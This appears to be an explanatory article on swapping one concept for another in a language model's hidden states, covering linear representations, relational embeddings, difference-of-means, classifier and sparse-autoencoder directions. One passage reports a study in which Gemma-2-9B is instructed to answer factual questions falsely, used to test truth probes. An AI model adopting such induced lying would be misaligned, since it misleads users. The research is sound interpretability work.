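# Replacing one concept with another in a language model's hidden states

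## What it means to swap a concept inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, and whoever runs the model can read those numbers, change them and let the computation continue. Steering means changing a model's output in this way without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). A concept swap is a narrower operation that removes one attribute of one person, place or thing from the model's internal state and inserts a different value of that attribute, so that a nurse becomes a lawyer, or a city in France becomes a city in Germany.

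The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for such work: a richer understanding of the model and more reliable control over it. A successful concept swap is relevant to both, since it changes what the model writes and provides evidence about how the model stores the attribute.

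Suppose a model is given the prompt "Anna has worked on the ward for ten years. This morning Anna". The prompt does not state Anna's job, but the model will probably go on to mention patients and medication, because it represents Anna as a nurse. The aim of a swap is to make the same model continue the same prompt as if Anna were a lawyer.

### From text to hidden states

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Anna" may be one token, while a rarer name may be split into several. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96). In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones. The second part, a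 small network called an MLP, processes each token's vector separately.

Neither part replaces the vector it reads. Each computes something and adds the result:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + \text{output of layer } l$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A hidden state is the residual stream's value for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

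In the lowest layers, the hidden state of the second "Anna" holds little beyond the name. Some layers later, attention may have added information from "ward" and "ten years", so the state can hold something like "nurse". The state of the first "Anna" cannot, because attention in these models doesn't use later tokens, and "ward" comes after it. The subject's attributes collect at the last token of its name, called the subject token, and later tokens get them from there through attention. This makes the subject token a natural place to edit.

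Elhage and colleagues point out that, because the design is additive, information in the residual stream stays there until a layer actively deletes it. A vector that an experimenter adds halfway up should therefore reach the layers above. However, Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some components delete information by reading it and writing its negative. A later layer could also fetch "nurse" again from the token "ward", which an edit at "Anna" does not change.

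At the top of the stack the model turns the hidden state of the last token into probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write $\lambda(x)$ for that final state after a text $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ for a vector that the model keeps for each word $y$ in its vocabulary. Then

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big)$$

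The model picks a word according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. For two candidate words, such as "clients" and "patients", the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is $\lambda(x)^\top(\gamma(\text{clients}) - \gamma(\text{patients}))$. Adding a vector $v$ to the final state changes this quantity by $v^\top(\gamma(\text{clients}) - \gamma(\text{patients}))$, whatever the text. So, at least at the last step, adding a fixed vector changes the odds between two words by a fixed factor.

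### Why an attribute might be a direction

The linear representation hypothesis extends this from pairs of words to attributes in general. It holds that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of its hidden states. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a compact formal version, in which a hidden state is a sum of one vector per concept:

$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

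In this picture, Anna's hidden state is roughly the sum of a vector for her name, one for "woman", one for "nurse", and many others. The vector for "nurse" is a concept direction. If the sum is accurate, turning Anna into a lawyer means subtracting the "nurse" vector and adding the "lawyer" vector, which leaves the other terms unchanged.

Park and colleagues found that researchers had been using the phrase "linear representation" in three ways. It can mean that all pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, differ along a common line. It can mean that a linear formula can measure the concept from the hidden state. Or it can mean that adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. A concept swap requires this third kind of linear representation. They proved that, under suitable assumptions, the three meanings are connected, and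 adding the right vector raises the probability of the intended value without disturbing concepts that can vary independently of it. For example, the language of a text can vary independently of whether the text is about a man or a woman.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied in theory why training would produce such directions. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, they analysed a simplified model of text and showed that the next-token objective and the bias of gradient descent (the standard training procedure) together promote linear representations. They confirmed some of the theory's predictions on LLaMA-2.

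This carries over to Anna less well than the simple sum suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that both theoretical results concern the last layer. But experiments mostly find the clearest directions and the most effective edits in the middle layers, and nobody has a good explanation for the mismatch. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false. For example, transformers arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of those features.

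Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and set of test inputs. An experiment they review shows how much the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello, then used linear formulas to read the state of the board from its hidden states. They could identify each piece's colour with 62–75% accuracy, but could identify whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent with 99% accuracy. The survey also reports that the map from a subject to its attribute tends to be linear when training text often mentions the two together. For example, the map from country to capital is linear, but the map from company to chief executive is not.

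Occupations raise a further difficulty because "nurse" has no opposite. Male and female can sit at two ends of one line, but a line from nurse to lawyer has no sensible place for plumber. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the earlier theory to concepts without a natural contrast. In practice, this means a swap uses a separate direction for each occupation.

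### The basic edit

Call the attribute value to be removed the source concept and the one to be inserted the target concept. In words, the edit takes the hidden state, adds some amount of the target direction and subtracts the same amount of the source direction:

$$\text{new state} = \text{old state} + \text{strength} \times (\text{target direction} - \text{source direction})$$

For Anna, the source direction is "occupation: nurse" and the target direction is "occupation: lawyer". This form of the swap subtracts a preset amount of the source direction, even if the state contains none of it. Other forms first measure how much of the source direction is present and remove exactly that amount.

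Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, ran this edit on a large scale. Given the text "Paris is part of", they subtract a direction for being part of France from the hidden state of "Paris", add one for being part of Germany, and check which country the model now prefers. Their formula is

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta \lVert h \rVert (v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{source}})$$

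where both directions have length 1 and $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the hidden state. The steering strength thus grows with the state it acts on, which is sensible because the length of a hidden state can differ a good deal from layer to layer. It also makes the relative edit size (the length of the change divided by the length of the original state) easy to work out: it is $\beta$ times the distance between the two directions. If the directions are at right angles and $\beta$ is 0.1, the change is about 14% of the state's length. Sakata and colleagues make this change at the subject token in every layer, so the total push is larger than that.

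An edit counts as a success if the model afterwards gives the target a higher probability than the source. The causality score is the share of edits that succeed. On Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the score averaged 0.56 over five domains: places, persons, organizations, organisms and research topics. Repeating the edits with random directions of the same length lowered the score to 0.0014, so the direction of an edit matters, not just its size. Still, a little under half of the original edits failed by a fairly lenient standard.

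Steering, as in a concept swap, changes a model's hidden states only while the program keeps applying the change. More familiar ways of changing a model's output alter its prompt or its weights. Prompting changes the text that the model reads, for instance by adding "Anna is a lawyer". Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which changes its weights for every later prompt. Weight editing changes only selected weights, to alter a particular fact.

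### Reading an attribute is not the same as finding what the model uses

The usual way to look for an attribute in hidden states is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts the attribute. Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as the period when probing flourished and researchers built a long catalogue of what hidden states contain. However, a good probe for "nurse" often doesn't provide a good direction for editing.

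Part of the reason is that a probe learns whatever helps it predict. Park and colleagues give the example of a training set in which French text is disproportionately about men, so a probe for language could also pick up on gender. A probe for "nurse" might similarly respond to hospitals, night shifts and women, and subtracting its direction from Anna's hidden state would then remove some of each. It is also possible that the hidden state contains the information but the later layers do not read it from that direction. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a representation forms from the claim that the model uses it, and only an intervention can test the second.

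Directions that reliably identify a concept can still work poorly for swapping it. The "persons" data of Sakata and colleagues are close to Anna's case, since they group people by occupation (Babe Ruth is under "baseball player"). In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right occupation for 85% of people, but swaps along those same directions succeeded only 25% of the time. In the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 92% and 69%. Qwen3 must still use some information about occupations, because the researchers kept only people whose occupations it could already name, but the directions that were good enough for reading the occupation were not effective for changing it.

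Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined in finer detail the gap between what a probe can read and what affects a model's answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-weight model, to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a truth probe built by other researchers. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into thousands of simpler features, they ranked features once by how closely they line up with the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer reacts to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. Removing 16 shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped it on 6%, and removing random features on 1%. On held-out statements the difference between shared and probe-only features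 was smaller, 12% against 8.5%, so the probe-only features probably do affect the answer, but less than the probe's accuracy would suggest.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's hidden state can contain the right answer even when the model outputs a wrong one. When a model answered wrongly, a probe on its final layer could still recover the right answer 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

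### Word vectors and the first steering vectors

The idea of doing arithmetic on meanings is older than transformers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that, in the word vectors of earlier neural networks, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Such analogies work less consistently than this famous example suggests. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors from 2014, reached 75% on one set of analogies but fell below 30% on a larger and more varied one. Around 2016, researchers working on images made generated faces smile by shifting an image generator's internal state along a particular direction.

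In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) trace this line of work in text generation back to a 2020 system that used a separate classifier to adjust a model's hidden states. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues extracted "steering vectors" that could make a model reproduce chosen sentences almost perfectly without changing its weights, though each vector had to be optimized separately. Two methods from 2023 were closer to present practice: Inference-Time Intervention, which pushes models towards true answers, and REMEDI, which learns an edit from a written description.

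Turner and colleagues' own method, activation addition, skips the optimization. It runs the model on two short prompts, "Love" and "Hate", records the hidden states at one layer and subtracts the second set from the first. It then multiplies the difference by a chosen number and adds the result to the hidden states of the user's actual prompt. The model originally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but after this change it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

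Adding a vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL, at the layer where it worked best, raised the share of continuations containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. In another model, OPT, a vector cut the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but made the text somewhat less fluent. Both models were small even when the experiments were run.

"Love" minus "Hate" already has the form of target minus source, but it changes the mood of the whole text, whereas a swap for Anna should leave her colleagues on the ward unchanged. A single pair of prompts also may not give a reliable direction, because the two prompts may differ in ways unrelated to the concept. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, then averaged the difference over many pairs of examples. Im and Li (2025) later proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering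 Methods* that this average is the single vector that moves one set of hidden states onto the other with the smallest mean squared error, though this doesn't guarantee a good result in any individual case.

### The decisions a swap involves

Changing Anna's profession to lawyer this way first requires finding the two concept directions. They can come from averaged examples, from a probe, or from a linear relational concept, which inverts an approximation of the model's step from subject to attribute. REMEDI instead trains a separate component that turns the sentence "Anna is a lawyer" into an edit to the hidden states.

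The practitioner next decides whether to subtract a preset amount of "nurse", as in the formula above, or to measure how much is present and replace it. Then they choose which layers and tokens to edit and how strongly, since too weak an edit leaves Anna a nurse and too strong an edit can ruin the text. After that, they check whether the edit changed anything else. Anna should have the same name and ten years of experience, and the other people in the story should have the same jobs as before. Finally, they decide whether to edit the hidden states at all, since adding four words to the prompt might have the same effect.

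## Obtaining the directions for the old and the new attribute

The swap formula uses one vector for "occupation: nurse" and another for "occupation: lawyer". Training does not label these vectors, so researchers have to estimate them from examples. They can average hidden states, train a classifier on them, or pick out features with a sparse autoencoder. The relational method instead approximates how the model gets from a name to an attribute and then reverses that step. It takes more mathematics than the other methods, but it made better swaps than averaging or a classifier in a direct comparison.

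### The path from a subject to its attribute

In the text "By profession, Marie Curie is a", the subject token is "Curie". By the middle layers, the hidden state $s$ at this token contains a good deal of information about Marie Curie. Later layers copy some of that information to the final token, "a". The model predicts "physicist" from $o$, the last layer's state at that final token. If the rest of the text stays the same, $o$ is a function of $s$, written $o = F(s)$, though a very complicated one.

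Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a much simpler function could stand in for $F$ when the relation is fixed, for example to "has the occupation". Their candidate is the linear relational embedding (LRE), which consists of a matrix and a constant vector:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

The matrix comes from calculating how $o$ responds to tiny changes in $s$. The full table of responses is the Jacobian, $J$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number in $o$ changes as the $j$-th number in $s$ changes. Standard software can compute it exactly, with the same calculus that training uses. Close to one particular state $s_0$, such as Curie's, the function is then roughly

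$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0) = J s + \big(F(s_0) - J s_0\big)$$

The part in brackets does not depend on $s$, so it is a constant. A Jacobian from Curie alone may not suit other people, so Hernandez and colleagues average over $n$ examples of the relation:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

They used eight examples per relation. They put the other seven before each example as completed sentences, so that the model would continue with an occupation and not with, say, "woman". For most relations, the results levelled off after about five examples.

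The averaged matrix $W$ underestimates how much $o$ changes. In four relations that Hernandez and colleagues measured, the real change was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as $W$ predicted. They attribute this to layer normalization, a step that rescales vectors inside the model. They therefore multiply $W$ by 2.25 when they use an LRE to predict GPT-J's answers, but not when they make edits.

### Reversing the step

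An LRE answers the question "given this person, what is the occupation?". A swap needs the reverse: which change to the person's state would produce a different occupation? Suppose $o$ is Curie's answer state and $o'$ is the answer state from running the model on someone who is a lawyer. Subtracting one LRE equation from the other removes $b$ and leaves $o' - o = W(s' - s)$. The required change is therefore

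$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

In practice, the exact inverse makes poor edits because it can amplify small errors in $o' - o$. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, can split $W$ or any other matrix into separate channels. Each channel takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a factor, and outputs the result along another direction. Reversing a channel means dividing by its factor. Suppose one channel multiplies by 5 and another by 0.01, and $o' - o$ contains an error of 0.1 along each channel's output direction. After the division, the error is 0.02 in the first channel and 10 in the second. Errors from a few weak channels like the second can outweigh the part of the edit that concerns occupations.

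A low-rank pseudo-inverse, $W^\dagger$, reverses only the strongest $r$ channels and drops the others:

$$W^\dagger = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, v_i u_i^\top$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the factor of the $i$-th channel, $v_i$ is the direction it reads and $u_i$ is the direction it writes. Keeping too few channels also hurts performance, since some of the dropped ones carry the attribute. In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) found that performance on Llama-2-7B peaked at a rank of about 200. The model's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so this rank discards over 95% of the channels. Hernandez and colleagues chose a separate rank for each relation, such as 131 for people's occupations and 17 for the gender of a name.

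Chanin and colleagues turned this calculation into reusable concept directions, which they call linear relational concepts (LRCs). The vector for "occupation: lawyer" is

$$\tilde v_{\text{lawyer}} = \text{mean over lawyers of } W^\dagger (o - b), \qquad v_{\text{lawyer}} = \frac{\tilde v_{\text{lawyer}}}{\lVert \tilde v_{\text{lawyer}} \rVert}$$

The formula subtracts the constant from one lawyer's answer state and maps the result back through the directions that $W$ amplifies most. This estimates what a subject's state must contain for the model to answer "lawyer". Averaging over several lawyers reduces the influence of features specific to one of them. Dividing by the length gives a unit vector, so the size of the edit can be set separately.

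All occupations share the same $W$ and $b$, so before the division by length, the lawyer vector minus the nurse vector is $W^\dagger(o_{\text{lawyer}} - o_{\text{nurse}})$. This is the same edit that Hernandez and colleagues make, but with averages in place of single examples.

Chanin and colleagues also changed how they fit the LRE. The original version models only the first token of an answer, so it cannot distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill Clinton". They instead average over all the answer's tokens. They also read $o$ from layer 21 of Llama-2-7B rather than the last layer, and leave out examples the model answers wrongly, because its state may not contain the attribute in those cases.

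### Which relations the approximation fits

Hernandez and colleagues tested LREs on 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, mainly with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. They kept only the facts the model got right. Their first measure, faithfulness, is how often the LRE predicts the same first token as the full model. It exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations.

Their second measure is a causality score, the share of edits after which the new answer is the model's top prediction out of the whole vocabulary. Averaged over relations, the score was 81%. This is somewhat optimistic, since they picked the layer and rank that gave the best edits for each relation. The text after an edit usually stayed fluent. For example, with "Apple" swapped for "Google", GPT-J continued "Siri was created by" with Google and added that it "has become a huge success within Google Maps".

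Relations about jobs and companies did worse than this average, with one exception:

| Relation (GPT-J) | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical workplace of an occupation | 24 | .55 | .94 |
| Occupation of a person | 31 | .49 | .66 |
| Company that makes a product | 30 | .31 | .54 |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | .21 | .49 |
| Chief executive of a company | 287 | .06 | .31 |

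For comparison, the capital of a country scored .88 and .99. Swapping someone's occupation, the case closest to Anna's, worked about two times in three under the best settings. With three other phrasings of the question, the occupation score was between .55 and .58. The occupation result is also based on only about 130 of the 821 people, because GPT-J could not name the occupation of the rest.

Edits succeeded more often than the LRE predicted the right answer in nearly every relation, so an edit can evidently work even if the approximation is too rough to recover the answer. In the extreme case, chief executives, GPT-J could name dozens of them, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. They conclude that the model uses a more complicated, non-linear process here. They also noticed that the worst relations have names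 of people or companies as answers, and suggest that a model may be unable to encode so many different answers linearly in a single layer.

The link between linear maps and joint mentions in the training text appears to have a threshold. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tracked this link through the training of the OLMo models, whose training data are public. Once a relation's average number of joint mentions was high enough, a good LRE was very likely to exist, even early in training.

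Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, emphasize the subject more than the relation. They computed averaged Jacobians for the neutral text "X is known for" and checked how highly the result ranked the model's answer to a specific question, such as what X's native language is. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this ranking correlated with the faithfulness of LREs at 0.74, though the Jacobians were computed without any information about the question. Their explanation is that an attribute is linear if the model readily associates it with the name. When writing freely, the model mentioned a city's country 96% of the time and a person's listed occupation 25% of the time.

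Some of that weakness is due to the data. Hernandez and colleagues' dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the model associates that name most strongly with "whistleblowing", apparently because of a Norwegian law firm called Thommessen. Its associations for the actor Barry Sobel fit a rabbi, Henry Sobel. An LRE's failure on such people is little evidence about whether occupations are linear. Scores can also be too high. Many universities' names start with the token "University", and the model answered with that token for 54 of 91 people, which counts as correct.

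Eight examples may also be too few. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2026) trained linear probes on much larger sets of examples in five models. Each probe ranked all the tokens in the vocabulary, and its score was the reciprocal of the right answer's rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second). The best layer averaged 0.69 for attributes of people and 0.58 for attributes of companies. So the hidden state may contain a linear trace of the attribute even when the LRE is poor. But these results only concern reading the attribute, not changing it.

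$W$ may also fail to isolate the relation it was fitted to. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's LRE to the subjects of every other relation. They found that the matrices extract coarse properties that several relations share. For example, the matrices for "country of a capital city" and "country of a food" both extract "country of X".

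Rohweder and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the subject-dependent part, $Ws$, of an LRE for capitals with the one from an LRE for largest cities. The combination still gave 12 of 22 capitals, as many as the original. In their experiments, the constant $b$ mostly determined which attribute the LRE produced. If this holds for occupations too, reversing $W$ could change Anna's whole field of work, including her likely employer and education, along with her job title. Neither group tested such edits.

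### How well the directions swap attributes

Chanin and colleagues compared LRCs with two simpler ways to get a direction, using the same dataset. One was a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that separates two groups by the widest margin. The other averaged the hidden states of subjects that share an attribute. They dropped relations in which every subject has its own answer, as with capitals, because these leave no unseen subjects to test on. They used half of the remaining examples to fit the directions and half to test them.

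For each test subject, they picked a new attribute value at random and made the same kind of edit as Sakata and colleagues, using a strength they tuned for each model. Accuracy in the table below is how often the direction that best matches a subject's state is the right one.

| Direction | Llama-2-7B accuracy | Llama-2-7B causality | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRC | .81 | .78 | .81 | .84 |
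| LRC, last layer and first token only | .74 | .78 | .78 | .86 |
| Support vector machine | .73 | .69 | .75 | .76 |
| Averaged states | .70 | .55 | .73 | .56 |

The criterion for causality is again only that the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, even if a third answer is more likely than both. For example, an edit meant to replace France with Germany passes even if it makes Spain and Italy the most likely answers, as long as Germany is more likely than France. The .84 for GPT-J therefore isn't evidence of an improvement over the .81 that Hernandez and colleagues got with their stricter criterion. The two studies also used different relations and edited different numbers of layers.

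The evidence that LRCs outperform the SVM is stronger for editing than for classification. In GPT-J, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the SVM was more accurate in two of the five random splits of the data. For edits, LRCs did better in all five splits on both models. As the second row of the table shows, taking $o$ from an earlier layer and using all the answer's tokens made LRCs better classifiers but did not improve the edits.

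Both alternatives were tested in fairly weak forms, though. The SVM had no constant term, so its boundary had to pass through the origin. The average hidden states for nurses and lawyers have a lot in common, so once scaled to length 1 they point in nearly the same direction, and the difference between them is small. Chanin and colleagues report a single edit strength for each model rather than one for each method. At that strength, the edit with averaged states may have been too small, and the .55 probably understates how well averages can work.

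Surprisingly, Chanin and colleagues got better directions for an attribute value, such as "located in France", when they fitted the LRE on an example with a different value, such as a city in another country. They used a single training example per LRE. When the example had the same value as the direction they wanted, accuracy was .31 and causality .31. When it had a different value, accuracy was .69 and causality .70. They say they do not understand why, but suspect that examples with other values have a regularizing effect, keeping the direction from fitting chance features of the data.

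The formula suggests a more specific reason, although Chanin and colleagues do not give it. With one training example $s_1$, the constant is $b = F(s_1) - W s_1$. If the same example also supplies the answer state, $o = F(s_1)$ and $o - b$ equals $W s_1$. The direction is then a filtered copy of one French city's hidden state, and nothing in it distinguishes France from other countries. With an example from Japan, $o - b$ also contains the useful part, which is the difference between the two answer states.

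Rohweder and colleagues measured a closely related effect. One version of their method subtracts the states of eight reference people from the subject's state before reading it out. For 61 French speakers, the token "French" ranked 47th when none of the reference people spoke French, 115th when four did and 665th when all eight did. In both cases, it is better to fit the LRE on a mixture of occupations, even if only the lawyer direction is needed.

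LRCs have other limits that affect someone like Anna. They need at least one example for every new attribute value, whereas REMEDI can build an edit from a sentence. LRCs also assume that the attribute is in the subject token's state, but models sometimes retrieve a fact through attention and add it only at the final token. A correct answer doesn't prove that the state contains the fact, because the model may be guessing. GPT-J, for example, names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any made-up person called Eastwood. Finally, both studies used real people whose occupations the model had learned in training, whereas Anna's job comes from the words "on the ward" in the prompt. A lawyer direction from famous lawyers may also work on her, but these experiments don't establish that.

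### Differences of means

The simplest alternative is the averaged contrast behind contrastive activation addition:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \text{ with the attribute}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ without it})$$

For Anna, one set could describe lawyers and the other nurses, which gives a single vector for the whole swap. Or the second set could describe people in many other jobs, which gives a separate direction for each occupation. This method doesn't require inverting a matrix or computing a Jacobian, and the attribute can be something like a mood, which doesn't have to be the answer to a question about a named subject. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) describes work in which researchers recovered vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way and shifted the model's choices by steering along them.

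Im and Li compared differences of means with other methods on seven behaviours, such as refusing requests or seeking wealth, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They measured how often the steered model picked the answer that showed the behaviour, and differences of means scored highest on all seven. On refusal, the method reached 90%, against 80% for a classifier and 64% for the main component of the differences, another common choice.

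The main component is the direction along which the differences between paired examples vary most, which may not be the attribute's direction. In Im and Li's idealized case, every positive example differs from its negative partner by the same vector. The average difference is then that vector, but the differences don't vary, so there is no main component. In their real data, the main component was almost perpendicular to the direction that separated positive from negative examples.

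An average keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, including those unrelated to the attribute. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds vectors that push a model from one word to another (for example, from "treasury" to "bank"), lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and framing among the common ones. If the texts about lawyers are longer and more formal than the texts about nurses, the vector will make Anna's story longer and more formal too. Using pairs of texts that are identical apart from the occupation reduces this problem, but lawyers and nurses also differ in pay, gender balance and workplace, and an average cannot separate these differences from the job itself.

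### Classifier directions

A linear classifier assigns a weight to each number in the hidden state, and the list of weights is a vector that can serve as a concept direction. The classifier needs labelled texts but no matched pairs, and it can give little weight to features that nurses and lawyers share. But like any probe, it may rely on cues that the later layers do not use.

The classifier's weights also don't reliably show how far to move. In Im and Li's idealized case, the classifier found roughly the right direction, but the vector was much too short. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) deals with this by combining the two methods. It takes the direction from a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier), scales it to length 1 and multiplies it by the gap between the two groups' averages along that direction. Another compromise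 is discriminant analysis, which also corrects for how states vary within each group.

*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) obtains a linear direction from a non-linear classifier. It trains a classifier at each layer, finds the direction in the hidden state to which the classifier's output is most sensitive, and uses that direction for steering. As few as 64 labelled prompts per concept were enough, and the vectors could steer towards things like a programming language or Shakespearean English. Earlier methods based on contrasting examples failed for some of these concepts.

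It is unclear which of the two simple methods is better for swaps. The classifier beat averages in the LRC benchmark, by .69 to .55 on Llama-2-7B, but lost to them in Im and Li's tests. The short edits described above may partly explain the first result. The tasks also differed. Im and Li tested behaviours with two opposite poles, while the LRC benchmark has relations with dozens of possible values, as is the case for occupations.

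### Sparse autoencoder features

A trained sparse autoencoder already provides a set of feature directions, some of which may represent the old and new attributes. This method doesn't require writing contrasting texts, but the right features can be hard to find because a single concept may be spread over many features and layers.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of features that are active together. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, prompts such as "The capital city of China is". For every token, they recorded the five most active of the 16,384 features at each layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and discarded any feature that responds to more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining features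 formed separate clusters, including one for China and one for capital cities.

To swap China for Nigeria, Deng and colleagues set every feature in the China cluster to zero and turned up the features in the Nigeria cluster. When they asked for the capital of China, the model answered "Abuja". When they asked for the language, it gave "English" a probability of 71%, followed by "Yoruba" at about 6%. Across ten countries, swaps produced the new country's capital 98% of the time, its currency 93% of the time and its language 96% of the time. The test questions were worded differently from the prompts used to find the clusters.

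When China was removed but Nigeria was not inserted, the model's top answer for China's capital became Madrid, with a probability of 39%, ahead of Warsaw and Rome. The model still answered with a capital city, but one in the wrong country. Removing the source concept alone therefore leads the model to substitute a more or less arbitrary country, so a swap also requires inserting the target concept.

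Using a group of features for each country also helped. When Deng and colleagues used only the most influential feature, the success rate fell from 96% to 83%. The method was less effective outside geography. Swapping the word to be translated worked 75% of the time, and swapping verbs in tasks such as forming the past tense worked 48% of the time.

These country swaps are easier than Anna's in one respect. They replace the subject of the question, and the capital, currency and language change with it, whereas Anna's swap must change only her occupation. The closest equivalent to a country cluster would be a cluster for "nurse", which could be hard to find because the published descriptions of features are unreliable. None of the features in the clusters from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, while some clusters for the word "beautiful" included features about Scotland.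 Deng and colleagues had to choose clusters by hand, partly by removing them and watching how the answers changed. Their edit also replaces each hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, which is never quite exact.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) avoids the search by giving the model named directions during training. Its model, Steerling-8B, has a library of more than 33,000 concepts, and a module just before the output makes the predictions depend partly on them. Strengthening or weakening a concept is then a simple edit along a known direction. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The method doesn't help with a model that already exists, or with an occupation missing from the library.

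### Which text and which token to read

All of these methods start from recorded hidden states, and their results depend heavily on where those states come from. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) varied the token at which it read the state while keeping the texts and the method fixed. Across 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, it reports a "massive gap" in how well the resulting vectors steered the model.

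In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied both the text and the token from which they took the hidden states, using three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They tried to make the models mention a given thing (such as cats), adopt a style, refuse requests or talk nonsense. Texts that already showed the behaviour, such as answers full of emoji, were the worst source. Averaging over the tokens of such answers gave vectors that worked 20% of the time. Vectors from a prompt that asked for emoji, read at the last token before the answer began, worked 48% of the time.

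They think a state is useful when the model is about to do something. A state recorded afterwards may show that the word "lawyer" has occurred without containing what leads the model to write it. They tested this on 16 tasks with one-step answers, such as giving the opposite of "big". States from just before the answer steered the model far better than states from text that already included "small".

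The hidden state at the last token before an answer also contains much information unrelated to the attribute, such as the format of the conversation and the grammar of the unfinished sentence. Ye and colleagues remove this information with a method they call tail subtraction. To get a direction for dogs, they give the model an instruction and a few example answers about dogs, followed by a final question and the unfinished sentence "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They record the state at "my". Then they run the same question and unfinished sentence without the material about dogs, and subtract the second state from the first. Averaging such differences raised the success rate from 60% with ordinary contrasting examples to 86% on Gemma 2 9B, from 35% to 55% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 58% to 73% on Qwen2.5 7B.

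These figures are for the best layer and strength in each case, so a first attempt will probably do worse. With ordinary contrasts, the main component did better than the average on all three models, the opposite of what Im and Li found. The choice of formula mattered less after tail subtraction, which made the source states cleaner. The two formulas were then level on Gemma and within five percentage points of each other on the other two models.

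The relational method already follows part of this advice, because the original LRE takes $o$ from the token just before the answer and $W^\dagger$ then maps it back to the subject token. With differences of means, one could record the state at the end of "Anna works as a", with and without several sentences about lawyers before it. That would give a direction for a token where the model is about to name a job, but the edit has to take place at "Anna". Ye and colleagues added their vectors only to tokens that the model was generating, so they did not test whether such a direction also works at a name in the prompt.

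## Learning an edit from a written description

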